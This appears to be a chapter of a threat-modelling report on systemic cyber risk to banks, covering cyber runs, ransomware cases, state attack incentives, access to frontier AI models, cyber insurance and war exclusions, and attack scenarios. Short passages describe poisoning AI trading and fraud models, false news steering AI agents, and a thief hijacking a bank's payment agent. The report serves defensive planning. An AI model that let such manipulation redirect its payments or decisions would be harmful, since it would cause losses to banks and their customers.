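Depositors could make a shortage far worse by withdrawing their money. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) describes a run in which companies and investment funds withdraw large deposits from a bank because they fear losing access to their accounts. In an ordinary run, depositors fear that the bank is insolvent. In a cyber run, the bank may be sound, so its good reputation offers little protection, and news of an attack on one bank can start withdrawals at another.

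Duffie and Younger examined 12 of the largest US banks, which held $2.8 trillion of such deposits in 2018. They tested an average large bank against withdrawals of 24%, 50% and 75% over 30 days, with most of the money leaving early. The bank survived the first two and ran moderately short of cash in the third because selling bonds takes time, but it could have covered the gap by borrowing against them.

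Custody banks, which look after securities for investors, were less protected than the average bank in the sample. They held cash and easily sold assets equal to only about 50% of these deposits, compared with about 80% at large commercial banks. If 75% of these deposits left, a custody bank would be short by about a quarter of them even after using all of those assets. Duffie and Younger acknowledge that the withdrawal rates are guesses, and Younger worked for JPMorgan, one of the banks in the sample.

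They worry more that payments could seize up even if every bank survives. Companies that moved their cash to money market funds would have safe money that was hard to use, because these funds are not connected to the payment system and could not handle a surge of payroll and supplier payments.

Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that a run might start at banks or services that still work rather than at the attacked bank. People race to withdraw because those who arrive first get paid, but a bank whose systems are down may be unable to pay anyone. Customers of the working institutions can still withdraw, and they wonder who will be next.

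An attacker may be able to start a bank run without breaking into any system. In June 2014, depositors ran on Bulgaria's largest domestic bank after emails falsely suggested that it was short of cash. The claim was believable because another bank had just got into trouble. AI makes such messages easier to write and adapt, but the attacker still has to send them when people are ready to believe them.

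### Strategic harm by ordinary criminals

In January 2023, ransomware hit ION, whose software many brokers use to process derivatives trades. Kotidis and Schreft note that several European and American banks and brokers had to process trades by hand. One broker, StoneX, could not carry out its usual checks on payments and transfers. The US derivatives regulator postponed its weekly report on traders' positions because firms could not supply the data, so officials temporarily had less information about the market than usual.

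Ransomware hit the New York broker of ICBC, China's largest bank, in November 2023. The broker settled trades in US government bonds, and its systems failed while trades were waiting to settle. According to press reports at the time, the broker temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion and needed money from its parent to repay the debt. A messenger reportedly carried settlement details to other firms on a USB stick.

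The LockBit gang claimed both attacks. No public evidence suggests that it wanted to keep data from a regulator or disrupt the market for US government debt. It wanted ransoms, and the wider harm came from its victims' position in the market. A bank therefore cannot rate the possible damage from criminals as low just because they have no interest in causing it.

The ICBC case also carried a political risk. The victim belonged to a bank controlled by the Chinese state, and the disruption affected the Treasury market, where the American government does most of its borrowing. During a military crisis, officials in either country could have mistaken the same attack for the other government's work.

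Criminals can also cause widespread harm through the number of attacks they launch. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, points out in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that stability depends on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Suppose ten important institutions each have a 0.1% chance of an outage on any working day, independently of one another. Two or more would be down on the same day about once in 90 years. If AI raised the chance to 1%, this would happen about once a year. A tenfold increase in individual outages would therefore make overlapping outages nearly a hundred times as frequent. The rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever outages are rare and independent. A state does not have to rely on chance, because it can plan several attacks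 for the same day.

### Would a state break a system it depends on?

No publicly known state attack has stopped a system on the scale of Fedwire, SWIFT or CLS. One explanation is that a state with a large stake in the financial system would hurt itself by attacking it, and its spies would lose a source of intelligence. The state also could not be sure it would confine the damage to its enemy. According to later press accounts, American officials considered freezing Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by cyberattack before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but dropped the plan partly because they feared causing wider financial disruption.

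This reasoning is weakest for states such as North Korea and Iran, which sanctions have already shut out of the financial system. A state's stake can also shrink quickly. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which left Russia with less money in the system to protect. Duffie and Younger add that some attackers may find the prospect of systemic damage attractive in itself.

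War also changes how states weigh such attacks. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, denial-of-service attacks disrupted Ukrainian banks, and the American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The attack that Predatory Sparrow claimed on Iran's Bank Sepah also came in wartime.

These cases fit the argument from self-interest, because the targets were the enemy's own banks and the attackers probably did not rely on them. The Iranian contractors who attacked American banks from 2011 also flooded the banks' public websites with traffic but did not attack the shared systems that settle payments between banks. On this evidence, a country's domestic payment system is a more likely wartime target than a global network that both sides use. However, only a handful of incidents have been detected, and one attack on a global network would do more harm than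 all of them combined.

Peacetime restraint also does not rule out pre-positioning, in which a state gains hidden access now for use in a later crisis. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had done this at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Finance was not among the main sectors they listed. China may be sparing banks, or its access to them may be better hidden. It may also not need access to banks, because a payment system cannot run for long without telephone lines and power.

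A threat model can deal with this disagreement by estimating peace and crisis separately. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious crisis with a hostile state in any year, a 30% chance that the state would then attack the national payment system successfully, and a 0.1% chance in a calm year. The overall risk is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.6% a year.

More than nine-tenths of it comes from the crisis, so a team that judges the state only by its behaviour in calm years would estimate 0.1% and make almost no preparations.

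### Finance as irregular warfare

The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* argues more broadly that AI turns finance into a tool of irregular warfare, meaning indirect pressure that a government can deny. AI agents could run thousands of coordinated transactions, corrupt the data that trading models rely on, spread rumours about a bank and bet on the resulting fall in its share price. Each round of panic would create the price movements that the next round exploits. A state could achieve its aim by making people doubt a payment system, even if the system kept running.

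The article's most direct evidence is an episode in March 2025, when several Western institutions supposedly detected unusual trading caused by poisoned data. The article gives no source and says the details are confidential, so this is weak evidence. The better-documented cases are ransomware by gangs linked to Russia and cryptocurrency theft by North Korea. They show that states profit from financial crime or tolerate it, but not that states use AI to destabilise markets. A Chinese text that says financial war is as destructive as bloody war is evidence only of what some strategists have imagined.

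Wang and Saxena found that false news can change what an AI trading agent does, which supports parts of the mechanism, but they did not test whether many agents could together move a real market. The Bulgarian bank run shows that rumours can drain a bank's deposits without AI.

A team can include rumours combined with an outage as a plausible state attack, since each has happened separately. It has much less reason to plan for swarms of agents that steer markets over months. The Atlantic Council's claim that AI may make attribution harder is more credible, and harder attribution would weaken one of the main reasons for restraint.

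### Who gets the best models

Governments can also gain or lose an advantage through access to frontier AI models, which defenders use to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, which the ESRB reports were at first mainly American. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems European banks used every day, while no European institution could see the findings. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, eventually became the first EU institution to join the programme.

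That access did not last. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The European Commission responded that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version, but ENISA was cut off, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

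The ESRB concluded that Europe cannot take access for granted, and that a foreign government could use it for leverage. Its July account describes access as revoked, but the United States had already relaxed the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

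ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model at the time. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so ENISA's September access already lags behind the newest models.

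Giving ENISA access to a model does not give banks access to it. An agency that tests a model can warn the sector about flaws in common software, but it cannot search every clearing house's private code. The ESRB noted that the access programmes did not reach every member state even when they expanded into the EU.

How much a three-month delay matters depends on the attacker. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that holds, a defender who waits three months has one to four months before criminals can download something similar. Repairing old banking software can take longer. Against a state with immediate access to the best models, the defender has no head start.

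The states with the earliest access are not necessarily the most likely attackers, however. The ESRB's concern about leverage applies most to the United States, where the companies that restricted these models are based. North Korea and Russia have no comparable companies and would have to rely on open models, stolen copies or resold access. Faster access for defenders would reduce Europe's exposure to hostile states, but Europe would still depend on American models, which is a separate risk.

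The June order is strong evidence that access to AI models can end overnight, but weaker evidence that the US government was pressuring Europe, because the stated reason was security and American customers lost access too. The reason makes little difference to a bank's threat model, since any bank that used those models to check code or sort alerts lost part of its defence for more than two weeks without being attacked. A bank's inventory should record which government could order each AI supplier to stop service, and what staff would immediately use instead.

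## Insurance, reinsurance and the transfer of losses across borders

A bank that loses money in an attack may recover some of it through risk transfer, in which another party agrees by contract to bear a possible loss. That party is often abroad and usually passes part of the loss on to someone else. Some of these contracts cover an attack by a criminal but not one by a state, even when the damage is identical.

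### Following one loss

Suppose an attack on a bank's payment software costs the bank $150 million in repairs, lost business and compensation to customers. Its cyber policy, from a London insurer, pays up to $100 million after the bank has borne the first $10 million. The bank therefore bears the first $10 million and the last $40 million, and the insurer pays the $100 million in between.

Under a quota share contract, a reinsurer in Switzerland takes half of the insurer's premiums and pays half of its claims. The reinsurer sends $50 million to London, and the insurer bears the other $50 million.

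The insurer has also sponsored a catastrophe bond. Investors have put $200 million into a Bermuda company that exists only to hold their money. They earn a high rate of interest, but if a single event costs the insurer more than $500 million after reinsurance, the company uses their money to pay the insurer the excess, up to $200 million. One bank's claim is far too small to trigger the bond.

Now suppose the attack exploited a flaw in software that 20 banks use, each bank loses the same amount, and all of them have the same policy with this insurer.

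| Who bears the loss ($ million) | One bank hit | 20 banks hit |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 50 | 1,000 |
| London insurer | 50 | 800 |
| Swiss reinsurer | 50 | 1,000 |
| Bondholders | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 3,000 |

The banks have passed on two-thirds of the loss, much of it to other countries. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, published in September 2026, describes cyber as one of the most heavily reinsured kinds of insurance. Reinsurers pass on little of the risk they take, so large losses would fall on a small number of companies. A Swiss reinsurer that had lost $1 billion might then charge more, or offer less cover, to insurers in countries the attack did not affect.

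### One attack, many policies

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the risk that one event causes many policyholders to claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 200 banks for $100 million each, and each bank has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The insurer's average payout is $200 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance that eight or more banks claim in the same year is only about one in 1,000. If the banks instead all share one piece of software and claim together when a flaw in it exposes them, the average is still $200 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $20 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

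AI that finds flaws in common software makes the second pattern more likely. Customers take time to install a fix after the supplier publishes it. Suppose half of the banks still without the fix install it every ten days. An attacker who needs 30 days to build a working attack finds 25 of the 200 banks still exposed, while one who needs a single day finds 187. The faster attack raises possible claims from $2.5 billion to $18.7 billion. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes frontier models shortening the time needed to build an attack, and identifies unpatched software as the leading entry point in many incidents.

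Snape reported in *How Anthropic's Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* that insurers began worrying about cyber risk aggregation before Claude Mythos was widely available. But S&P credits AI-assisted defence with helping to limit the size of claims so far.

Insurers have also added to accumulation. S&P notes that competition has led some to cover business that clients lose when a supplier is attacked, so one outage at a cloud company can now trigger policies held by thousands of its customers. AI suppliers create a similar exposure. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), the broker Gallagher Re thinks dependence on a few model companies makes simultaneous claims more likely. Those claims could fall under professional liability, employment and directors' policies as well as cyber policies, because many of these policies do not mention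 AI.

Whether the catastrophe bond pays depends on what counts as one event. If an AI agent breaks into the 20 banks separately, using the same method each time, the insurer may have 20 events that each cost it $50 million. The bond would then pay nothing, and the insurer would bear the whole $1 billion. Attacks like those ShinyHunters claimed in June, which targeted PeopleSoft users one by one, could start a dispute over this definition.

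### NotPetya and Merck

Insurers have long used war exclusions, clauses that deny cover for war, because a war can damage most of their customers at once. The best-known case testing such a clause after a cyberattack involved the American drug company Merck.

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a hijacked update to M.E. Doc, accounting software that companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. According to the court's opinion in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, 2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit a large bank and the country's biggest oil producer. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid, but most could not recover their files.

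Merck put its damage at about $1.4 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023). It held 26 property policies covering up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Most of its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely responsible.

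Merck's insurers lost in 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023, when eight of them were still disputing about $699 million. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action. The trial judge had also said that the insurers knew about state cyberattacks and could have rewritten their old clause, but never did. Merck disputed that Russia was responsible, and neither court had to decide whether it was.

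New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties settled just before the argument in January 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The case is good evidence that traditional war exclusions give insurers weak grounds for refusing cyberattack claims. It is much less useful for predicting how judges would read newer clauses, which mention cyberattacks by name.

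### Lloyd's rule and the model clauses

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of insurers, called syndicates, sell cover under common rules. More than a fifth of the world's cyber premiums pass through it. In August 2022, Lloyd's told syndicates to put an exclusion for state-backed attacks into every standalone cyber policy that started or renewed from 31 March 2023.

Lloyd's required syndicates to exclude, at a minimum, losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Syndicates also had to make clear whether the exclusion applied to computers outside that country, and how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. Some summaries make the rule sound broader. *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, describes it as excluding losses from any state-backed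 attack.

Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, explained the reasoning in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024). A state may attack to disrupt another country, so it may design its attacks to cause the widespread failures that insurers cannot afford. She acknowledged that other attacks can also be systemic, and that many state attacks are not.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's insurers, had already published four model clauses in November 2021, and it revised them in January 2023. They differ in ways that could decide who pays for an attack on a bank:

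- *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, from 2021, applies to attacks "by or on behalf of a state". It excludes attacks made in a war, retaliation between seven named powers, and attacks that seriously harm a country's functioning or security. The main evidence is whether the government of the country where the computers are located blames another state. The insurer can hold back payment while it waits for that government, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a state.
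- *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, from 2023, is the strictest. It excludes every attack by a state, including one that only copies or removes information.
- *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, in one of its 2023 versions, excludes attacks connected with war and attacks that seriously harm a country. It covers lesser state attacks up to a separate limit, which is zero unless the parties write in a figure. This version has no rules on evidence.
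- *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, from 2023, excludes the same two groups of serious attacks and has no special limit for the rest. If the attack was not part of a war or the preparation for one, it still covers computers outside the country that suffered the serious harm.

The 2023 clauses define a state attack as one carried out by a state, at its direction or under its control. This definition may not cover a gang that a government merely tolerates. In the versions of No. 1 and No. 4 that deal with evidence, the insurer and the insured consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, such as an official accusation. The insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies.

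Clauses 2, 3 and 4 name "financial institutions and associated financial market infrastructure" as essential services whose disruption can count as serious harm to a country. An attack that stops a national payment system would very likely qualify, though one that stops a small bank probably would not.

By 2024, Lloyd's was sorting the market's clauses on state-sponsored cyber-attacks into seven types. It has since banned policies without an adequate exclusion, and insurers that want to cover attacks made in a conventional war must now sell that cover as a clear, separate product. Similar rules apply to reinsurance. Many versions of the clauses remain in use, as Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* noted in April 2026, so two banks hit by the same attack can have different cover.

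Even No. 4, the most generous of these clauses, would be hard to apply to NotPetya. A court might find that the attack had seriously harmed Ukraine but that Merck's computers in New Jersey were covered because they were outside Ukraine. An insurer could reply that Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014 and that the attack was part of that war, so the exception for computers elsewhere did not apply.

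### The same loss with two attackers

In this version of the 20-bank example, all the banks' policies contain clause No. 4, and the attack stops most payments in their country for several days. Fifteen of the banks run their systems in that country, and five run theirs from data centres in a neighbouring country that continues to function normally.

If a ransomware gang carried out the attack, the exclusion does not apply, however badly the country suffered. If a hostile state did it in peacetime, the 15 banks with systems at home lose their cover and the other five keep theirs, so the insurer's claims fall from $2 billion to $500 million. If the reinsurance contract instead uses the stricter clause No. 1, the insurer still has to pay the five banks but cannot recover anything from its Swiss reinsurer.

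| Who bears the loss ($ million) | Criminal | State | State, with stricter reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| London insurer | 800 | 250 | 500 |
| Swiss reinsurer | 1,000 | 250 | 0 |
| Bondholders | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If the attacker is a state, $1.5 billion in losses shifts back to the banks when they are already short of cash. If the state attacked as part of a war, the exception for the neighbouring country no longer applies and the banks bear all $3 billion.

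A state-directed thief such as Lazarus falls between the two. Suppose it steals $60 million from one bank, with little effect on the country. Clause No. 4 leaves the bank's cover in place, No. 2 may reduce it, and No. 1 removes it. Banks often insure stolen money under a separate crime policy, so the team has to read that policy's war exclusion as well. For a bank that fears North Korean theft more than sabotage, the choice between No. 1 and No. 4 may matter more than the policy limit.

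### When nobody can tell who did it

AI could make states and criminals harder to tell apart, because both can rent the same models to write their code and messages. Using a rented model can also leave new evidence in the AI company's records, but running an open-weight model privately does not, so those attacks in particular will probably become harder to attribute.

In a civil case the insurer generally has to show that a state was more likely than not behind the attack, so doubt about who did it favours the 15 banks in principle. If the evidence supports an 80% probability that a state was responsible, the insurer wins and the banks get nothing. If the attackers' use of AI reduces that probability to 45%, the insurer owes the banks $1.5 billion.

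The parties are likely to settle, and delay can hurt the banks more than a poor settlement. Merck's dispute ended six and a half years after the attack, though some of its insurers had settled earlier. A bank that has to make payments tomorrow can't use money that may arrive years later. Governments may not speed up the process, because they may not want to reveal secret evidence, and a finance ministry that publicly blames a foreign state could cause its own banks to lose their insurance.

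Insurers who can no longer prove state involvement could instead exclude attacks according to the damage, whoever caused it, as many cyber policies already do for failures of power and telephone networks. One type of clause that Lloyd's permits moves partly in this direction. It still requires a state-backed attack, but sets the threshold by broad damage to infrastructure and by whether a state responds with force, both of which are easier to observe than who wrote the code. But cover would then depend on what a government decided to do after the attack, which no bank can predict when it buys the policy.

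### What insurers have done since Mythos

At the end of April 2026, Garlick (2026) found in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* that insurers' early response to Claude Mythos Preview centred on policy wordings and exclusions, and much less on prices. Insurers had begun adding AI exclusions before Mythos. The American law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that they are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a client with several policies may find that none covers an AI loss in full.

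Not all insurers want exclusions. Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* reported in May that Beazley, a large cyber insurer, was among those moving towards explicit AI wording instead. In October the head of cyber at the insurer HSB argued for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber policies (Snape, 2026, *You can't really separate them*). A bank has good reason to agree. If attackers use AI routinely, an exclusion for AI-assisted attacks could remove most of the cover the bank pays for. It would also add a dispute over evidence of AI use to the existing one over evidence of state involvement.

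Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a September study in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND read the policy wordings that American insurers file with regulators. Some insurers excluded AI losses, but most filings did not address them. The researchers classed insurers as silent on AI losses by elimination, so the count may include some that deal with AI in contracts they do not have to file.

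Cyber insurance prices have fallen as the threat has grown. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* reports a fourth consecutive year of falling rates. Executives at several insurers and reinsurers said in the spring that the market had not accounted for AI-enabled attacks that hit many clients together (Snape, in *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing*). S&P attributes the fall to competition and plentiful capital, and notes that most insurers still make a profit. It thinks prices will most likely rise gradually, but also describes a worse outcome in which claims and expenses exceed premiums, and insurers raise prices sharply and reduce cover. Some insurers are already tightening terms or withdrawing where they have too much exposure.

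Changes to loss models are harder to find. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* suggests that actuaries may want to revisit how often they expect attacks, especially through shared points of failure such as Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but it does not give a revised estimate.

Catastrophe bonds give one of the few public views of modelled losses. In December 2025, four months before Mythos, Beazley raised $300 million with a bond in three parts, whose terms are set out in Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*:

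| Starts paying when one event costs | Modelled chance of paying | Expected loss, a year | Spread investors receive, a year | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| $600 million | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| $1 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

Investors wanted the largest reward, relative to the modelled loss, for the most extreme events. This suggests that they trust the models least there, though they also want compensation for the risk that their money is locked up for a long time while claims develop. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reported in July that the investment firm Man Group thinks existing bonds can withstand Mythos. Investment managers have an obvious reason to say so, but Man Group may well be right. If frontier AI doubled the expected loss on the last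 part to 1.64%, the 7% spread would still be more than four times that loss.

Few cyber catastrophe bonds appeared in 2026. By mid-July, S&P had counted one new deal, the reinsurer Hannover Re's $35 million Cumulus Re bond, while AXIS and Swiss Re had not renewed theirs. By September, nobody had issued a cyber bond that year of the kind sold widely to large investors under US Rule 144A (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). S&P attributes the shortage mainly to cheap reinsurance, which left insurers with little reason to pay bondholders, so it is weak evidence that investors fear AI. In late November, Beazley returned to seek at least $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The price it pays, compared with the spreads from December 2025, will be a better sign of how investors rate the new risk.

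### A $3.5 trillion scenario

All these sums are far smaller than the largest estimate of what an attack on payments could cost. In October 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payment system that disrupts businesses worldwide (Lloyd's, *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn*). In the model, the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The total is a probability-weighted average of three severities, the mildest costing $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion.

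The figure measures lost economic output, most of it uninsured, and is nearly 400 times the roughly $9 billion that cyber insurers worldwide collected in premiums in 2022. The model assumes a severe shock in the first year and full recovery by the third, and adds up the effects as they spread from country to country. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* finds that countries lose more if they depend heavily on online commerce and finance.

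The probabilities are less clear than the losses. Lloyd's gives the mildest case a 3.32% chance of happening within five years, and also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. A 3.32% chance over five years is about 1 in 150 per year, while 1 in 30 per year would be about 15.5% over five years. The published expected loss of $140 billion fits the total probability of 3.94% for all three cases:

3.94% × $3.5 trillion ≈ $138 billion.

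If the percentages are really annual, the expected loss over five years is several times higher.

Lloyd's itself notes that most payment firms run their own software and share few dependencies, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread this far. That argument has weakened since 2023, as firms have come to rely on the same few cloud and AI companies and AI has made sophisticated attacks cheaper. On the other hand, the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied hit a company through which more than 50 institutions sent their Fedwire payments, and staff at those institutions improvised well enough to keep the damage small. The $3.5 trillion figure is best read as an illustration of what a prolonged failure might cost, not as a forecast.

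### Should governments pay for the worst losses?

A backstop is a government's promise to pay part of insured losses above some level. The United States created one for terrorism in 2002, after insurers withdrew cover following the attacks of September 2001. In a September 2026 study with the London School of Economics, Swiss Re listed "extreme cyber accumulation" among the risks that by definition exceed what private companies can carry (Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital*). Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on those losses, but the comparison between premiums and the Lloyd's scenario supports its point.

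A government backstop could also fill the gap that war exclusions create. In the hypothetical case, the 15 banks lost $1.5 billion of cover because the attacker was a state. If the government had promised to pay 80% of such claims, it would owe $1.2 billion and insurers $300 million. The government could base payment on the damage, so that banks were paid before anyone had established who was responsible. Unlike insurers, it also has diplomatic and military means of discouraging hostile states.

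Opponents of a government guarantee worry that companies would spend less on security if taxpayers bore the worst losses, and that insurers would collect premiums for risks they had passed to the public. A government can reduce both problems by charging for the guarantee and making banks and insurers keep a share of the losses. Opponents can also cite S&P's report that private capital is abundant, though capital available to insure ordinary ransomware attacks may not be available for a loss of trillions.

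Borders make it harder to decide who should pay. The hypothetical loss passes through a London insurer, a Swiss reinsurer and a Bermuda company, and the software supplier may be American. The attacked country's taxpayers could therefore be protecting foreign shareholders, but if the country protected only its own insurers, it would not help banks that buy cover abroad. A guarantee would also be worth little if the attack damaged the government's ability to make payments. The case for a backstop is strongest for state attacks that stop essential services, because private insurers offer the least cover for them, and weakest for ordinary crime, which insurers still cover at a profit.

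### Insurance as a target

Insurers' files show which companies have cover and how much, which helps an extortionist decide whom to attack and what to demand. In 2021 a spokesman for the ransomware gang REvil told the news site The Record that insurers were attractive targets because their client lists could guide later attacks. In 2023 another gang, HardBit, asked victims to reveal their insurance terms so that it could set a ransom the insurer would pay. Gangs may exaggerate, and neither example shows how often they use stolen policies. Still, it takes a bank little effort to treat its own policy as sensitive, and an intruder who finds the $100 million limit on a shared drive knows roughly how much to demand.

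Fraudsters already deceive insurers with altered images. Allianz's UK business reported in 2024 that manipulated photographs and documents had become much more common in claims. The targets may have been clerks as often as AI systems. The experiment with mislabelled insurance claims shows that an attacker could also corrupt a fraud model's training data. The risk of attacks on pricing is inferred rather than documented. Most insurers buy catastrophe models from a handful of vendors, so an attacker who altered one model could make many insurers undercharge for the same risk without their noticing until claims arrived. Such an attack might benefit a state that wanted to weaken a country's insurers, but a thief would gain little from it.

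An attacker could also try to manipulate the trigger that makes a bond pay out. Beazley's bond pays according to the insurer's actual losses, which are hard to fake. Cumulus Re is parametric, meaning that it pays when a measured event occurs, in this case a major cloud outage. If such a bond paid after a ten-hour outage and engineers were about to restore service after nine, an attacker could trigger the payment by delaying them for an hour, or could try to falsify the measurement. Criminals would profit only if they were linked to the recipient of the money or could bet on the outcome, and a $35 million loss spread among investors would hardly interest a state. This threat is inferred, and will matter more if parametric cover grows.

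A state might also benefit from the way insurers react. If it attacks openly enough for insurers to prove its role, the attacked country's banks bear more of the loss ($1.5 billion more in the invented case). If it poses as a criminal gang, foreign insurers and investors share the loss, but the state is safer from retaliation. NotPetya's ransom demand is a documented example of such a disguise, though nothing suggests that its makers were thinking about insurance. After a large attack, insurers might also refuse to cover the country's banks, which would add to the damage without another attack. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after 2001, but it is again an inference that a state would plan for such a reaction.

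The threat model should therefore record how much the bank can expect to recover from each attack, and when. The hypothetical bank with systems at home can expect $100 million if the attacker is a criminal and nothing if a state has crippled the country's payments. In either case it will probably receive nothing in the first week, so it cannot treat its policy as cash available for payments.

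## Writing attack scenarios and testing against them

The team needs a specific attack in mind to work out how late wages would be afterwards, or what an insurer would pay. "A hostile state disrupts payments" is too vague to rehearse or to judge the bank's response against. An attack scenario describes a sequence of events in which one attacker uses one method against one target. Staff can talk it through around a table, or hired testers can try it on the bank's real systems.

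### Turning a prediction into a scenario

Two scenarios for the hypothetical bank's payment agent might look like this:

| Part of the scenario | Thief | State that wants payments to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | A hijacked customer account | A login stolen from the company that maintains the agent |
| Steps | Gains control of the agent's decisions, then sends payments to accomplices on a Friday evening | Reads payment records for a year, then makes the agent hold every payment on payday |
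| Attacker's decision | Whether to carry on after another bank freezes the first payment | Whether to act now or keep reading |
| Bank's decision | Whether to stop the agent and recall payments | Whether to switch the agent off and release payments by hand |
| Harm | Money that has gone by Monday | Thousands of people without wages |
| Signs that staff could see | Several new payees on one account in an evening | A maintenance login that reads far more records than maintenance requires |

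Each sign of an attack needs a log that would show it. If the bank does not record what the maintenance company reads, the team has found a weakness before running any test.

The team also needs a standard for judging the response. Suppose the thief gets the agent to release £50,000 every four minutes, and the bank can bear a loss of £250,000. Staff then have 20 minutes to stop the agent. If the thief uses an AI that sends a payment every 30 seconds, staff have two and a half minutes, which probably rules out any plan that involves telephoning a manager.

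The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* calls for much of the attacker's side of this table: the objective, the target, the attacker's intent and methods, and the stages of the attack, described with a framework such as ATT&CK. Its list omits the bank's own decisions, so a team writing scenarios for its own use should add them.

### The ESRB's three scenarios

In July 2026, the ESRB published three hypothetical scenarios in which attackers use frontier AI models. It intended them to aid discussion and did not suggest how likely they were.

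| | Theft from smaller institutions | Spying on banks and authorities | Disruption of core infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Organised criminals, and state-affiliated groups that want money | Highly capable states and their intelligence services | States with second-tier cyber abilities, and groups affiliated with them |
| Aim | Stolen assets, large transfers and ransoms | Long-term strategic advantage | Disruption and loss of public confidence |
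| Targets | Small and medium-sized banks, other financial firms, cryptocurrency firms | Large EU banks, central banks and supervisors | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, and the most important banks |
| Early effects | Some cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt and authorities have to wind up or rescue one bank | Hardly any | Serious disruption to key financial services |
| Later effects | Customers move their money to larger banks, and rating agencies downgrade smaller ones | Foreign competitors use stolen information to take business from EU banks | Severe, lasting damage to the EU's financial sector |

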